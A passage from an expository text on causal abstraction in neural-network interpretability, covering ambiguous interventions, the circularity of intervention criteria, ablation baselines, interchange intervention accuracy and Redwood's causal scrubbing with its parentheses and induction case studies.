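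The commuting condition rules this claim out. The abstraction map sends both settings to S = 3, so they translate into the same high-level intervention. But the high-level model has a single function y = f(S), and f(3) can't be both 6 and 3. S could still meet the condition if we allowed fewer interventions. If the inputs and the settings all have the form (s, 0), then y = 2S is exact. If they all have the form (0, s), then y = S is exact, and if the two neurons are always equal, y = 1.5S is exact. The correct prediction for S = 3 is therefore 6, 3 or 4.5, depending on which of these restrictions we choose.

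In an interchange intervention, the source input determines which combination goes in. Swapping from the source (3, 0) makes y equal to 6, and swapping from (0, 3) makes it 3, although the algorithm treats the two sources as equivalent. Grouping the sources by their value of S and comparing the results within each group reveals the problem.

An average over all sources can hide the fact that sources with the same sum give different outputs. Suppose that 95 of every 100 sources with sum 3 are (3, 0) and the other five are (0, 3). The model y = 2S then predicts 95 per cent of these swaps correctly, and its errors can be mistaken for noise even though it is wrong on every swap from (0, 3). Averaging the outputs hides even more. If the sources are (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3) in equal numbers, the outputs are 6, 5, 4 and 3. Their mean is 4.5, exactly what y = 1.5S predicts, although no single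 swap gives 4.5.

A worst-case measure would show an error of 3 in the first example and 1.5 in the second. Felekis and colleagues allow either an average or a worst case in their definition of abstraction error, and they cite earlier work that used each. Their method takes the worst case over the distributions of outside conditions, but it averages over interventions to keep the computation practical. A rare intervention with a bad result could therefore go unnoticed.

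We can also remove the ambiguity with a rule. For example, we can set S while keeping the difference d = h₁ − h₂ at its value on the base input. From the base (0, 0), setting S to 3 now means writing (1.5, 1.5), and y is 4.5. From the base (2, 0) it means writing (2.5, 0.5), and y is 5.5. Every swap has one definite result, but the results still depend on d, since

$$y = 1.5\,S + 0.5\,d$$

The rule makes the claim about S well posed, but the claim is false. Adding d to the high-level model would make the claim true, but the model would then be the hidden layer written in other coordinates and would not simplify it.

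### Ambiguous manipulations

Total cholesterol has the same problem as S. Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004) calls a manipulation ambiguous when the value of the manipulated variable doesn't determine the values of the underlying causes. In their invented example, HDL and LDL can each be low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when one is low and the other high. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 with high HDL and low LDL, but 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so setting total cholesterol to medium may lower the risk or raise it.

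They consider several ways an investigator could describe what this manipulation does, such as reporting the whole range of effects, putting a prior probability on the underlying settings, or saying "can't tell". Reporting only one of the possible effects would be misleading, and a randomised trial does that. If every patient in the treatment group takes the same drug, investigators may find a risk of 0.1, and they could not tell from the trial's data that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would have led to a risk of 0.8. An interpretability experiment can go wrong in the same way if all its source inputs come from one sentence template. The result will be clean and repeatable, but only for the combinations of activations that the template produces.

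In a second version of the example, the risk depends only on the total, so a medium total gives a risk of 0.3 however that total comes about. Spirtes and Scheines call such an effect determinate.

A determinate effect requires an exact coincidence. The two kinds of medium cholesterol must carry equal risks, just as h₁ and h₂ must have equal weights for S to have a determinate effect on y. Programs that infer causes from data usually rely on the assumption that such coincidences don't occur, and Spirtes and Scheines have to relax it to allow for determinate effects. Trained networks are more likely to have nearly equal weights than exactly equal ones. If y = 1.01h₁ + h₂, the two ways of setting S to 3 give y = 3.03 and y = 3. Whether S then counts as an abstraction depends on how much error the claim allows.

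### Reading the instruction as a lottery

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, try to keep summaries like S instead of rejecting them. They point out that existing definitions of abstraction generally require the "abstract invariance condition", under which two low-level values may share a high-level value only if everything downstream responds to both in the same way. The settings (3, 0) and (0, 3) violate this condition.

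Their example has three insurance plans. An insurer approves a claim with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, and with probability 0.1 under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap. A data scientist who records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive can't say what choosing a cheap plan does, since the answer is 0.9 for one cheap plan and 0.1 for the other. Xia and Bareinboim read "choose a cheap plan" as a lottery over the two, weighted by how often each occurs given the variable's parents. The parent here is the insurance company. One company sells plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, and the other does the reverse, so the probabilities of approval are

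$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$$

In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan, so once we fix the plan, the company makes no difference. If we fix only "cheap", the company still matters, because it affects which cheap plan the customer gets. The high-level diagram therefore needs an arrow from company to approval that the detailed diagram lacks. Xia and Bareinboim tested this with coloured images of digits, using a high-level variable that recorded only whether an image was light or dark. A model without the extra arrow failed to learn the correct effect, while the error of a model with the arrow fell as the number of samples grew.

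The lottery needs some adjustment for a neural network, because an input fixes h₁ and h₂, whereas the company leaves the plan partly to chance. If h₁ and h₂ don't sum to 3 on that input, it provides no distribution of settings with sum 3, and the experimenter has to take one from other inputs. If (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3) are equally likely among those inputs, setting S to 3 gives an output of 4.5 on average. This claim is well posed, but it is partly about the inputs that supplied the settings. If (3, 0) becomes more common among them, the average rises even though the network hasn't changed.

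### Sofia, Omar and the intervention on B

So far we have known what each change did to the neurons and only had to decide what to call it. In most sciences, we don't know even what a change did. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows how this lack of knowledge can make a causal model impossible to refute.

They begin with an invented dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which are jointly normal with means of 0, variances of 1 and 2, and a covariance of 1. No hidden common cause affects them, but Omar doesn't know which causes which. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and she proposes a test. If Omar intervenes to set B to 5, A should keep its mean of 0 and variance of 1, because changing an effect does not change its cause.

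On Omar's first attempt, A has mean 2 and variance 4, and B has mean 0 and variance 7. Sofia replies that this isn't the intervention she asked for, since B is not fixed at 5. On the second attempt, B is always 5, but A is always 1. Sofia says that Omar has intervened on A as well and should change only B. On the third attempt, B is always 5 and A has mean 0 and variance 1. Sofia announces that her prediction was correct and that A causes B.

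No result could have counted against Sofia, because she accepted an action as "setting B to 5" only when it produced the numbers she had predicted. Someone who thinks that B causes A could do the same. They would predict from Omar's original data that setting B to 5 gives A a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5. They could then dismiss the third attempt as an intervention on both quantities and ask Omar to keep trying until those numbers appeared. Sofia's conclusion may well be true (Jørgensen and colleagues assume that it is), but the experiment does not support it.

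Sofia's standard sounds reasonable because an intervention, by definition, leaves the mechanisms of all other variables alone. In a probabilistic model, a variable's mechanism is its probability distribution given its parents. Under Sofia's standard, an action counts as a given intervention if it gives the chosen variables the stated distributions, leaves the other variables' distributions given their parents unchanged, and creates no dependencies that the diagram excludes. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that these conditions hold together exactly when the model's prediction is correct:

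$$a \text{ counts as } d \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad P_a = P_{M;d}$$

Here $P_a$ is the distribution of the variables after the action a, and $P_{M;d}$ is the distribution that the model M predicts for the intervention d. They call a model valid if its prediction is correct for every action that counts as one of its interventions. They call this rule circular because it makes those predictions correct automatically. Every model that fits the data from before anyone intervened is therefore valid, including two models whose arrows point in opposite directions.

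### Four requirements that lead back to the circle

One might hope to avoid this by writing down what a good rule should do. Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements:

- **D1.** If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **D2.** An action never counts as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
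- **D3.** Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- **D4.** An action that creates dependencies excluded by the diagram doesn't count as any intervention.

For actions that change the distribution, the only rule that satisfies all four is the circular one, even though each sounds harmless. Suppose an action a counts as an intervention d. By D4, its result fits the diagram, so the model has some intervention b, perhaps one that replaces every mechanism, for which it predicts exactly this result. If we add b to the list under consideration, a counts as b by D1 and still counts as d by D3. By D2, the model must then predict the same result for b and d. So the prediction for d was correct, and the action could never have refuted the model.

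Any rule that allows experiments to refute a model must therefore fail at least one requirement. Jørgensen and colleagues examine five such rules.

| What counts as setting a variable | Given up | What can refute a model |
|---|---|---|
| Only changes that make the variable independent of its parents | D1 | An action that does this to some variables and changes others in a different way |
| Any change that gives the variable the stated distribution, whatever else it alters | D2 | An action that changes several variables at once |
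| An exact match if there is one, and otherwise the first candidate in a fixed order | D3 | An action with no exact match |
| Any change that leaves the other variables' distributions given their parents alone, even if it creates new dependencies | D4 | An action that creates a dependency the diagram excludes |
| Only the simplest action that gives the variable the stated distribution | D1 and D2 | A simplest action with a different result from the one predicted |

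They don't expect the third rule to be useful and include it only to show that D3 doesn't follow from the other requirements. The fourth rule can't refute any diagram with an arrow between every pair of variables, so it couldn't have helped Omar.

The cholesterol model can fail under the first rule. In the numerical version, LDL and HDL are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and a score for heart disease has mean 2·LDL − HDL. A model that uses only total cholesterol fits the ordinary data if it predicts a score of half the total. If an action raises the average LDL by 1, the total rises by 1 and the model predicts an average score of 0.5. The real average is 2, so the model fails. A defender of the circular rule would keep the model by saying that the action intervened on heart disease as well as on cholesterol.

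These rules can also lead us to reject good models. Suppose, as the paper does, that A causes B. Under the second rule, Omar's second attempt counts as setting B to 5, because B was 5, regardless of what happened to A. Sofia's model predicted that A would vary as before, and it didn't, so we would reject a correct model. The first rule correctly counts that attempt as an intervention on both variables, but it leads us to reject the model after Omar's first attempt. That attempt gave A a mean of 2 and left B dependent on A, so it counts as an intervention on A alone. Sofia's model then predicts a mean of 2 for B, but Omar found 0. Both rules work well only if we can exclude clumsy actions beforehand, and Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult.

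The fifth rule is to prefer simple actions, which excludes clumsy ones. To learn what smoking does to the heart, we wouldn't study people who took up smoking and rigorous exercise together. But "simple" needs a definition too. In another of their examples, a figure can move to any of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. On the left, the middle position gives a reward of −1 and the other two give +1. A high-level model predicts that going left brings +1 two times in three. The model is right if the simplest way to go left is the least specific one, a random choice among the three positions. It is wrong if the simplest way is the one with the fewest steps, because the figure then always goes to the middle position and gets −1.

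Scientists do refute causal models in practice. Jørgensen and colleagues say this is possible because protocols, background knowledge and conventions limit what counts as carrying out an intervention. They doubt that such a consensus exists for newer objects of study. For example, developers might try to make a language model more honest by training it on people's ratings of its answers or against a written list of principles. We have no shared convention for deciding whether these are two ways of carrying out the same intervention.

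### How far the problem reaches a neural network

In an appendix, Jørgensen and colleagues object that causal abstraction's map ω between interventions only moves the question of what counts as an intervention down a level. We know that an action sets S to 3 because it counts as a certain low-level intervention, but to know that it counts as that intervention, we would need a still more detailed model, and so on without end.

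Another example in the appendix shows that a prediction can depend on how the intervention is translated. The low-level variable is a number from 1 to 4, and the only interventions set that number. The high-level model describes it with two bits that behave like independent fair coins. This is a τ-abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's sense. Setting the number to 1 makes both bits 0. Under the second rule in the table, this counts as setting the second bit to 0, and the high-level model wrongly predicts that the first bit will stay random. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that τ-abstraction doesn't preserve validity. But under Beckers and Halpern's derived map, the same action counts as setting both bits, and the prediction is correct. The example is therefore not an objection to causal abstraction that uses the derived map, provided we know which low-level intervention was made.

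For a neural network, we do know which changes count as interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues treat networks as an exception to the regress because a network is built as a causal model, with its wiring as the diagram. An experimenter who wants a neuron to have the value 3 writes 3 into the computer's memory, and doesn't need to check the output to know whether it worked. They add that the circular rule does no harm at this level because, although other models would also count as valid under it, we have independent grounds for regarding one of them as the causal model.

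This is correct about writing values, but it doesn't settle what to call the change, as the two readings of "set h₁ to 1" showed.

High-level variables raise a similar worry. Nobody builds a neuron labelled "x + y" into a trained network, so researchers often locate such a variable by searching for a place where interventions succeed. One widely used method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of a layer's activations so that swapping the chosen coordinates has the effects that the high-level algorithm predicts. The researcher then calls those coordinates "x + y". Like Sofia, the researcher relies partly on a successful prediction to decide what counts as setting the variable.

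But unlike Sofia, the researcher can stop adjusting. Once the rotation is fixed, it determines which activations to write for every new pair of inputs, before anyone sees the output. If a swap then gives the wrong output on a new pair, it counts as a failure, and the researcher can't dismiss it as an intervention on something else. Sofia's prediction could have failed too if she had described a procedure for setting B in advance and Omar had followed it.

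A search can also fail outright. Suppose a network adds y and z first, so that one of its layers holds only the two numbers x and y + z. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) both produce (1, 5) in that layer. An algorithm that adds x and y first has partial sums of 3 and 4 for these inputs, so it predicts different outputs depending on which input the swapped-in value comes from. But the network receives the same activations either way, so its output must be the same, and no map, however complicated, can recover x + y from that layer.

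In a layer that still distinguishes the inputs, a success means less the more freely the search can choose its map. If the map is unrestricted, testing new pairs of inputs doesn't help, because the perfect fit that Sutter and colleagues proved to exist covers them too. The reasoning is then almost as circular as Sofia's, even though every neuron has a definite value that the experimenter can set exactly.

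### Removing a component: compared with what?

Ablation, the removal of a component's contribution, is one of the most common interventions in interpretability, but "remove it" is ambiguous even for a single neuron. The later layers need a number from that neuron, so the experimenter has to replace its activation with another value. The formula Mueller and colleagues use for the indirect effect includes a replacement value, z₂, but doesn't specify what it should be.

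Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the input of interest and averages 4 over many inputs, and the neuron feeds the output with a weight of 1. Zero ablation replaces the 5 with 0, so the output falls by 5. Mean ablation replaces it with 4, so the output falls by 1. Resampling ablation replaces it with the neuron's activation on another input. If that activation is 7, the output rises by 2. All three measurements are correct, but each compares the original activation with a different value.

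Zero ablation compares the neuron's actual activity with a silent neuron. This makes sense for a neuron that is usually inactive. Here, though, most of the measured effect comes from the neuron's typical level of 4, which has little to do with this input. The effect of zero ablation can also depend on how the network stores its numbers. We could store h − 4 instead of h and add 4 to the output's bias, the constant that a unit adds to its weighted inputs. The network would compute the same function, but setting the stored number to zero would now do what mean ablation did before. Later layers may also rarely or never receive a zero in normal use.

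Mean ablation keeps the typical level and removes only the variation around it, so the result depends on which inputs go into the mean. Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on every question and 3 on every statement, with equal numbers of each. If we take the mean over both, replacing the activation on a question with 4 lowers the output by 1. If we take it over questions only, the mean is 5 and the ablation changes nothing. A mean over questions can't reveal the neuron's contribution, because its activation is the same on every question, so the second result doesn't show that the neuron does nothing. The mean can also be a value that the neuron never takes, such as 4 in this example.

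Resampling uses only values that the neuron actually takes, but each replacement brings in information from another input. The output may change because the right information is missing or because the wrong information has replaced it. The result also depends on which input the replacement comes from, so experimenters usually average over many. Suppose the neuron takes the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 equally often, and the output equals the neuron's value. Replacing 5 by each of these lowers the output by 4, 2, 0 and −2, an average of 1, the same as for mean ablation. The two methods agree here only because the output is linear in the neuron. If the output is instead max(0, h − 4), it is 1 when h is 5 and 0 when we replace h by its mean. Under resampling it is 0, 0, 1 or 3, which averages 1, so the average effect is zero. As with S, individual swaps still change the output, here by as much as 2.

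The right baseline depends on the claim about the component. Someone who wants to shrink the network by deleting a neuron needs to know what happens when its output is set to zero, because later layers will receive zero from it unless the deletion also adjusts their biases. Mean or resampling ablation is more relevant to the claim that a neuron carries information about the particular input, and anyone making that claim also needs to state which inputs supply the mean or the replacement values.

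## Testing the claim with interchange interventions and causal scrubbing

Once a claim is definite enough to test, the experimenter makes many changes to the network and scores the results. With interchange interventions, the experimenter makes the same change in the network and the algorithm, and the two should then give the same output. With causal scrubbing, the experimenter changes only the network, in ways that should not affect its performance if the explanation is right.

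### Interchange intervention accuracy

To test whether a location L in the network plays the part of a high-level variable V, we give each of them, during the run on a base input b, the value it takes on a source input s. The swap scores 1 if the network and the algorithm then give the same output, and 0 if they don't. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the average score over a collection P of pairs,

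$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,s)\in P} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N^{L\leftarrow s}(b) = H^{V\leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

where N is the network, H is the algorithm, and the bracket counts as 1 when the equation inside it is true.

With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the three-number adder outputs 12 after the swap whether L₁ holds x + y or y + z, so we can't tell from this pair which one it holds. We can if we change the source to (4, 5, 7), because the output is still 9 + 3 = 12 if L₁ holds x + y, but 1 + 12 = 13 if it holds y + z.

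Suppose that L₁ really holds y + z and we test the claim that it holds x + y. After a swap, the network returns x + y′ + z′, while the algorithm returns x′ + y′ + z. These are equal only if x and z change by the same amount from base to source. That happens in 6.7 per cent of the million pairs, so this is the false claim's IIA. But we need to know which pairs were tested to interpret an IIA. If every test input is a run of consecutive digits, like (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), x and z always change by the same amount and the false claim has an IIA of 100 per cent.

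We also need to know how high the score would be by chance. A neuron with no effect on the output would score 6.7 per cent as a stand-in for x + y, because that is how often the base and the source have the same x + y. The chance score is much higher when there are fewer possible outputs. If the algorithm is "x₁ and x₂", with each input 0 or 1 equally often, such a neuron scores 75 per cent as a stand-in for x₁. The algorithm's output changes only when x₂ is 1 and the swap changes x₁, which happens a quarter of the time.

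*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and uses a small network to show how it differs from ordinary accuracy. The network is right on all four combinations of two truth values. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, each with 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 possible swaps. The network and the algorithm give different outputs on six of them, so the IIA is 81.25 per cent. One round of training on a swap, with the algorithm's output as the target, raises this to 100 per cent without changing any of the four ordinary answers.

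Geiger and colleagues point out that ordinary accuracy is IIA measured only on pairs where the base and the source are the same input. Such pairs raise the score of any accurate network without testing how it works internally. Eight of the 32 swaps in the small network use such pairs, and without them its IIA would be 75 per cent.

To test several variables together, we choose a separate source for each. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines IIA as an average over every base and every combination of sources. For the adder, swapping in L₁ and L₂ from separate sources gives 1,000³ (a billion) combinations of a base and two sources, so in practice we have to sample.

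*PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating high-level variables in networks, still uses IIA, with a task-dependent definition of "agreement". Its hypotheses specify where and how to intervene, but not which activation stands for which value. The method is convenient mainly because nobody has to specify how a network encodes a partial sum. IIA compares only final outputs because checking the intermediate variables too would require knowing that encoding.

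### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a post by researchers at an AI safety organisation. They describe a behaviour as an average over a dataset, most often the network's average loss, which is a penalty for wrong or unconfident answers. A hypothesis about that behaviour has three parts:

- a graph G of the network, including the calculation of the loss, which gives the right result on every input in the dataset;
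- an interpretation I, which is a simpler graph and corresponds to what we have called the high-level model;
- a correspondence c, which pairs each node of I with a different node of G, so that wherever I has an arrow, G has one too.

Researchers who use causal scrubbing often rewrite G before testing, and the dispute described earlier is about whether they may do so. The correspondence pairs nodes of I with nodes of G but doesn't translate their values. Scrubbing therefore tests the weaker claim that if two inputs give a node of I the same value, the activations they produce at its partner in G are interchangeable.

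In Redwood's example, the input is three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃, with a label that is true or false. Under the hypothesis, nodes A and B of the network check whether z₁ and z₂, respectively, are greater than 3, and node D combines the results with "or". Another node, C, also feeds D, but C and z₃ are not in I. The hypothesis permits an activation at A, B or D to be replaced with that node's activation on any input that gives it the same value in I. Anything that is not in I may be replaced with its value on any input at all.

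The algorithm starts at the output and works back. Let the reference input be (5, 6, 7), with the label "true".

1. For D, draw an input on which "z₁ > 3 or z₂ > 3" has the same value as on the reference input, for instance (8, 0, 4).
2. For A, draw an input that matches (8, 0, 4) on whether z₁ > 3, such as (5, 1, 9). For B, draw one that matches (8, 0, 4) on whether z₂ > 3, such as (2, 3, 8).
3. Compute A with z₁ = 5 and the other two numbers from a random input. Compute B with z₂ = 3 and the other two from another random input.
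4. Compute C entirely on a random input.
5. Feed these three activations into D, and compute the loss against the reference input's label.

z₂ was greater than 3 on the reference input, but it isn't in the run that supplies B. This is allowed because D is true either way. Each draw has to agree only with the draw one step nearer the output, which is why the procedure is recursive. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, prove that every node of the interpretation still receives its usual combinations of values, equally often, and that the inputs are otherwise as random as they can be.

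Scrubbing the adder should preserve its output, which is 6 for the reference input (1, 2, 3). We might draw (4, 1, 1), which also has a total of 6, and then take L₁ from (2, 3, 9), where x + y is again 5, and L₂ from any input with z = 1. If L₁ holds x + y and L₂ holds z, the output is 5 + 1 = 6. If L₁ holds y + z, it contributes 12 and the output is wrong.

Redwood uses resampling rather than zero or mean ablation because saying that a module doesn't matter usually means that its activations carry nothing relevant about the current input. Later layers may still rely on those activations having typical values. In one of Redwood's examples, a backup module takes over when another module outputs zero. The other module's mean output is zero, so mean ablation activates the backup and hides the module's contribution. Resampling avoids this zero output, so the backup stays inactive and performance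 drops.

The usual score is the percentage of loss recovered,

$$100 \times \frac{E_{\text{random}} - E_{\text{scrubbed}}}{E_{\text{random}} - E_{\text{model}}}$$

where $E_{\text{model}}$ is the network's ordinary average loss, $E_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss under scrubbing, and $E_{\text{random}}$ is its loss when someone shuffles the correct answers. The score is 100 if scrubbing does no damage and 0 if it does as much damage as shuffling. It can also go above 100 or below 0.

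### One input for every path

In the example, z₁ had one value on the path through A and another on the path through B. Treeification makes this possible throughout the graph by giving each path from input to output its own copy of every shared node.

A network with three paths shows what it adds:

$$B = x, \qquad C = x + B, \qquad y = B + C$$

On the input 1, y is 3. The input reaches y through B alone, through B and then C, and through C alone. If we give each path through B its own copy of B, we can send 1 down the first path, 10 down the second and 100 down the third, so that y = 1 + (100 + 10) = 111. Ordinary interchange interventions on the original graph can't produce 111 from the inputs 1, 10 and 100. If we run the network on 100 and take B's value from the run on 10, both uses of B change and y is 120. If we take B's value from the run on 1 and C's from the run on 100, y is 201.

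Geiger and colleagues close this gap by defining a *recursive* interchange intervention, in which the source run may itself contain a swap. For example, we run the network on 100 with B taken from the run on 10, and record C = 110. We then write that value into a run where B comes from the run on 1. The output is 111, without any copying.

Treeification can take a lot of computation. If a graph has 30 layers of two nodes, and each node feeds both nodes in the next layer, there are 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion. In their Alignment Forum comparison of such methods, Erik Jenner and co-authors say that computing a single scrubbed output can take time exponential in the size of the explanation, whereas one interchange intervention takes time proportional to it. There are also exponentially many sets of variables to swap in interchange interventions, but testing a modest sample may be enough.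 Causal scrubbing could likewise follow only a random part of the tree, though they don't know whether this would keep the benefits of the full version.

### Does a string of parentheses balance?

Redwood's first case study, from 2022, concerns a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The transformer was 99.99 per cent accurate on the random strings used in the experiments. Earlier work on the network had suggested that it tests whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and whether the opening ones ever outnumber the closing ones when the string is read from right to left.

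In the first hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 (head 0 of layers 1 and 2, counting from zero) apply the counting test, head 2.1 applies the nesting test, and nothing else contributes directly to the answer. To scrub it, the researchers took a reference string, ran the two counting heads on other strings with the same counting-test result, ran head 2.1 on a string with the same nesting-test result, and ran everything else on a random string. Across 2,000 samples, this recovered 88 per cent of the loss. When they changed the counting test to also require that the string start with an opening parenthesis, the figure rose to 93 per cent.

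Chan and colleagues admit that they could not have told from the 88 per cent alone that the first version needed correcting. The two versions of the test agree on most strings, and scrubbing penalises a wrong feature only on inputs where it differs from the right one.

They then made the hypothesis more detailed, for example by adding that heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from head 0.0, which computes the proportion of parentheses that are open. This version recovered 88 per cent. When they replaced head 0.0's output with its output on a random string, the score fell to 84 per cent, which they describe as significantly less. This is evidence that head 0.0 matters, but a specific account of what the head contributes scored only four points higher than the claim that it contributes nothing. A more detailed, position-by-position account of the nesting test recovered 77 per cent, or 84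 per cent after they corrected how the proportions were calculated. The hypothesis that combined the detailed accounts of both tests recovered 72 per cent.

These percentages make the explanation look better than it is. About 26 per cent of the strings are balanced, and giving every string a 26 per cent chance of being balanced would produce a loss of about 0.57 (using natural logarithms). On Redwood's scale that is 87 per cent of the loss recovered, with no knowledge of the network or the individual string. The figure is so high because the network is extremely confident, so shuffling the labels raises its loss to 4.30. Redwood chose this baseline because it wanted to explain the network's guesses, including confident ones, but Chan and colleagues warn that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction". Accuracy is easier to interpret here. Under the combined hypothesis the scrubbed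 network was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with about 74 per cent for always answering "unbalanced". This is evidence for the explanation, but it leaves a lot unexplained.

When Chan and colleagues split the input to head 2.1 at each position into four parts and drew each part from a different string, the score rose from 77 to 84 per cent. This was unexpected, because adding detail to a hypothesis permits more replacements and so should normally lower the score. Even when a string passes the nesting test at some position, the activations there can carry signs that it is unbalanced, and mixing parts from several strings dilutes those signs. They conclude that the improvement was not legitimate.

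### How does a network continue a repeated pattern?

The second study is about induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared before. If "Dursley" appears in a text as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and "D", "urs" appears again later, "ley" is a good guess for the next token. Researchers had already proposed a mechanism. An attention head compares a *query*, computed at the current token, with a *key* at each earlier token, and copies a *value* from the tokens whose keys match. In the simple account, a head in the first layer copies information about each token onto the token after it, so the key at the first "ley" carries "urs". An induction head in the second layer computes its query at the later "urs" from that token alone, matches it to this key, and copies "ley".

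Redwood tested this on a two-layer network with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The test used ordinary web text and measured loss only at positions where the last token was one after which induction tends to help. The network's loss at these positions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads ran on unrelated text. The percentages of loss recovered are fractions of this 0.053 difference, so they can't be compared with those for parentheses.

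| Hypothesis about what the induction heads use | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, with attention that doesn't depend on the text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The same, with the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The same, with four first-layer heads left intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
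| Three of those heads, in queries, treated as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| The same, with a rule for quotation marks and a few common tokens | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple account is right about the values but badly incomplete about the queries. Much of what it leaves out comes from heads that attend to every copy of the current token. The researchers recovered 91 per cent when they left four first-layer heads intact, but leaving a head intact doesn't explain it. They therefore preferred the last two versions, which recover a few points less but make more definite claims.

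Most of these hypotheses specify which paths through the network matter, but not what the network computes along them. Every node in the interpretation graph passes on everything it receives, so the hypothesis specifies only which arrows are missing. A score of 89 per cent therefore supports a claim about where information flows, but doesn't establish an algorithm for induction.

Both studies are small and now four years old. By May 2024, the Alignment Forum's topic page on the method, *Causal Scrubbing* (Wache, 2023), listed only two posts from outside the original series: *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, by Jérémy Scheurer, David Lindner and three co-authors, and Joseph Miller's *How To Do Patching Fast*. The main theoretical development since then is a 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues, which describes causal scrubbing, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and several other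 methods in the language of causal abstraction.

### Which test accepts what

Jenner and co-authors compare interchange interventions and causal scrubbing with two further tests. One is full causal abstraction, which is the commuting condition applied to every variable under every intervention. The other is the *locally consistent abstraction*, which Jenner had proposed himself. For each variable v of the high-level model it requires

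$$\tau_v\big(L_v(p)\big) = H_v\big(\tau(p)\big)$$

where p stands for the activations of v's parents in the network, $L_v$ is the network's mechanism for v, and $H_v$ is the algorithm's. This is the commuting condition for a single step of the computation, so nothing further downstream counts. The maps τ are explicit, and an explanation passes if any suitable maps exist, provided that the output translates as itself.

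An explanation that passes the full causal abstraction test also passes the local test and has an IIA of 100 per cent. Jenner and co-authors think there are probably no other implications between the tests, which would mean that in any other pair, each test accepts some explanations that the other rejects.

| Test | What the experimenter changes | What has to match | A bad explanation that can pass |
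|---|---|---|---|
| Full causal abstraction | Any set of variables | Every variable | One that includes a real mechanism with no bearing on the output |
| Interchange interventions | Any set of variables, using values from other inputs | The output, for each combination of inputs | One with an invented mechanism that never reaches the output |
| Interchange interventions, one variable at a time | A single variable | The output, for each pair | One that gives identical copies different jobs |
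| Causal scrubbing | Whatever the hypothesis treats as interchangeable | Average performance | "Everything matters", or one whose errors cancel |
| Locally consistent abstraction | The parents of one variable | That variable | One that mentions only one of two duplicates |

**Invented mechanisms.** Suppose the adding algorithm has an extra variable M = x × y that nothing else uses, and we assign it to a neuron that is always 0. Swapping M doesn't change the algorithm's output and swapping the neuron doesn't change the network's, so IIA stays at 100 per cent. Causal scrubbing also accepts the explanation, because it too measures only the output. The other two tests reject it because no map can turn a constant 0 into x × y. We could forbid variables that don't affect the output, but Jenner and co-authors don't know whether that would make the output-based tests as good as full causal abstraction.

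If some neuron computed x × y and no later layer used the result, full causal abstraction would allow M. The explanation would then describe the network accurately, but M would play no part in producing its output.

The **"everything matters"** interpretation has a node for every node of the network, and each one stores everything it receives. No two different inputs are then equivalent at any node, so causal scrubbing replaces nothing, performance can't change, and the explanation recovers 100 per cent of the loss for any network. Redwood uses a version of this interpretation as the upper end of its scale. The other tests reject it because a node that only stores its inputs doesn't produce the network's output. A high scrubbing score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis permits many replacements, and the method doesn't measure how many it permits. Chan and colleagues suggest a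 budget based on entropy, but say they haven't thought about it much. A commenter on the comparison replied that scrubbing could in principle also include interventions that change the interpretation's values, but that nobody had yet written up the extension.

Causal scrubbing compares only the average loss before and after scrubbing, so it can miss errors that cancel. Suppose a network's loss is 0 on half of its inputs and 2 on the rest, and scrubbing makes it 1 on all of them. The average is still 1, although the loss has changed on every input. IIA scores each pair of inputs before averaging, so a failure on one pair can't cancel a failure on another.

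Errors can also cancel within a single answer. In one of Redwood's examples, an induction head adds 10 to the network's score for the right token, an inhibiting head subtracts 3, and other components add 3. The total is 10, so the induction head alone seems to account for the whole score. Redwood doesn't expect exact cancellation to be common, but notes that a researcher who keeps adding helpful components until the numbers match could produce it without noticing.

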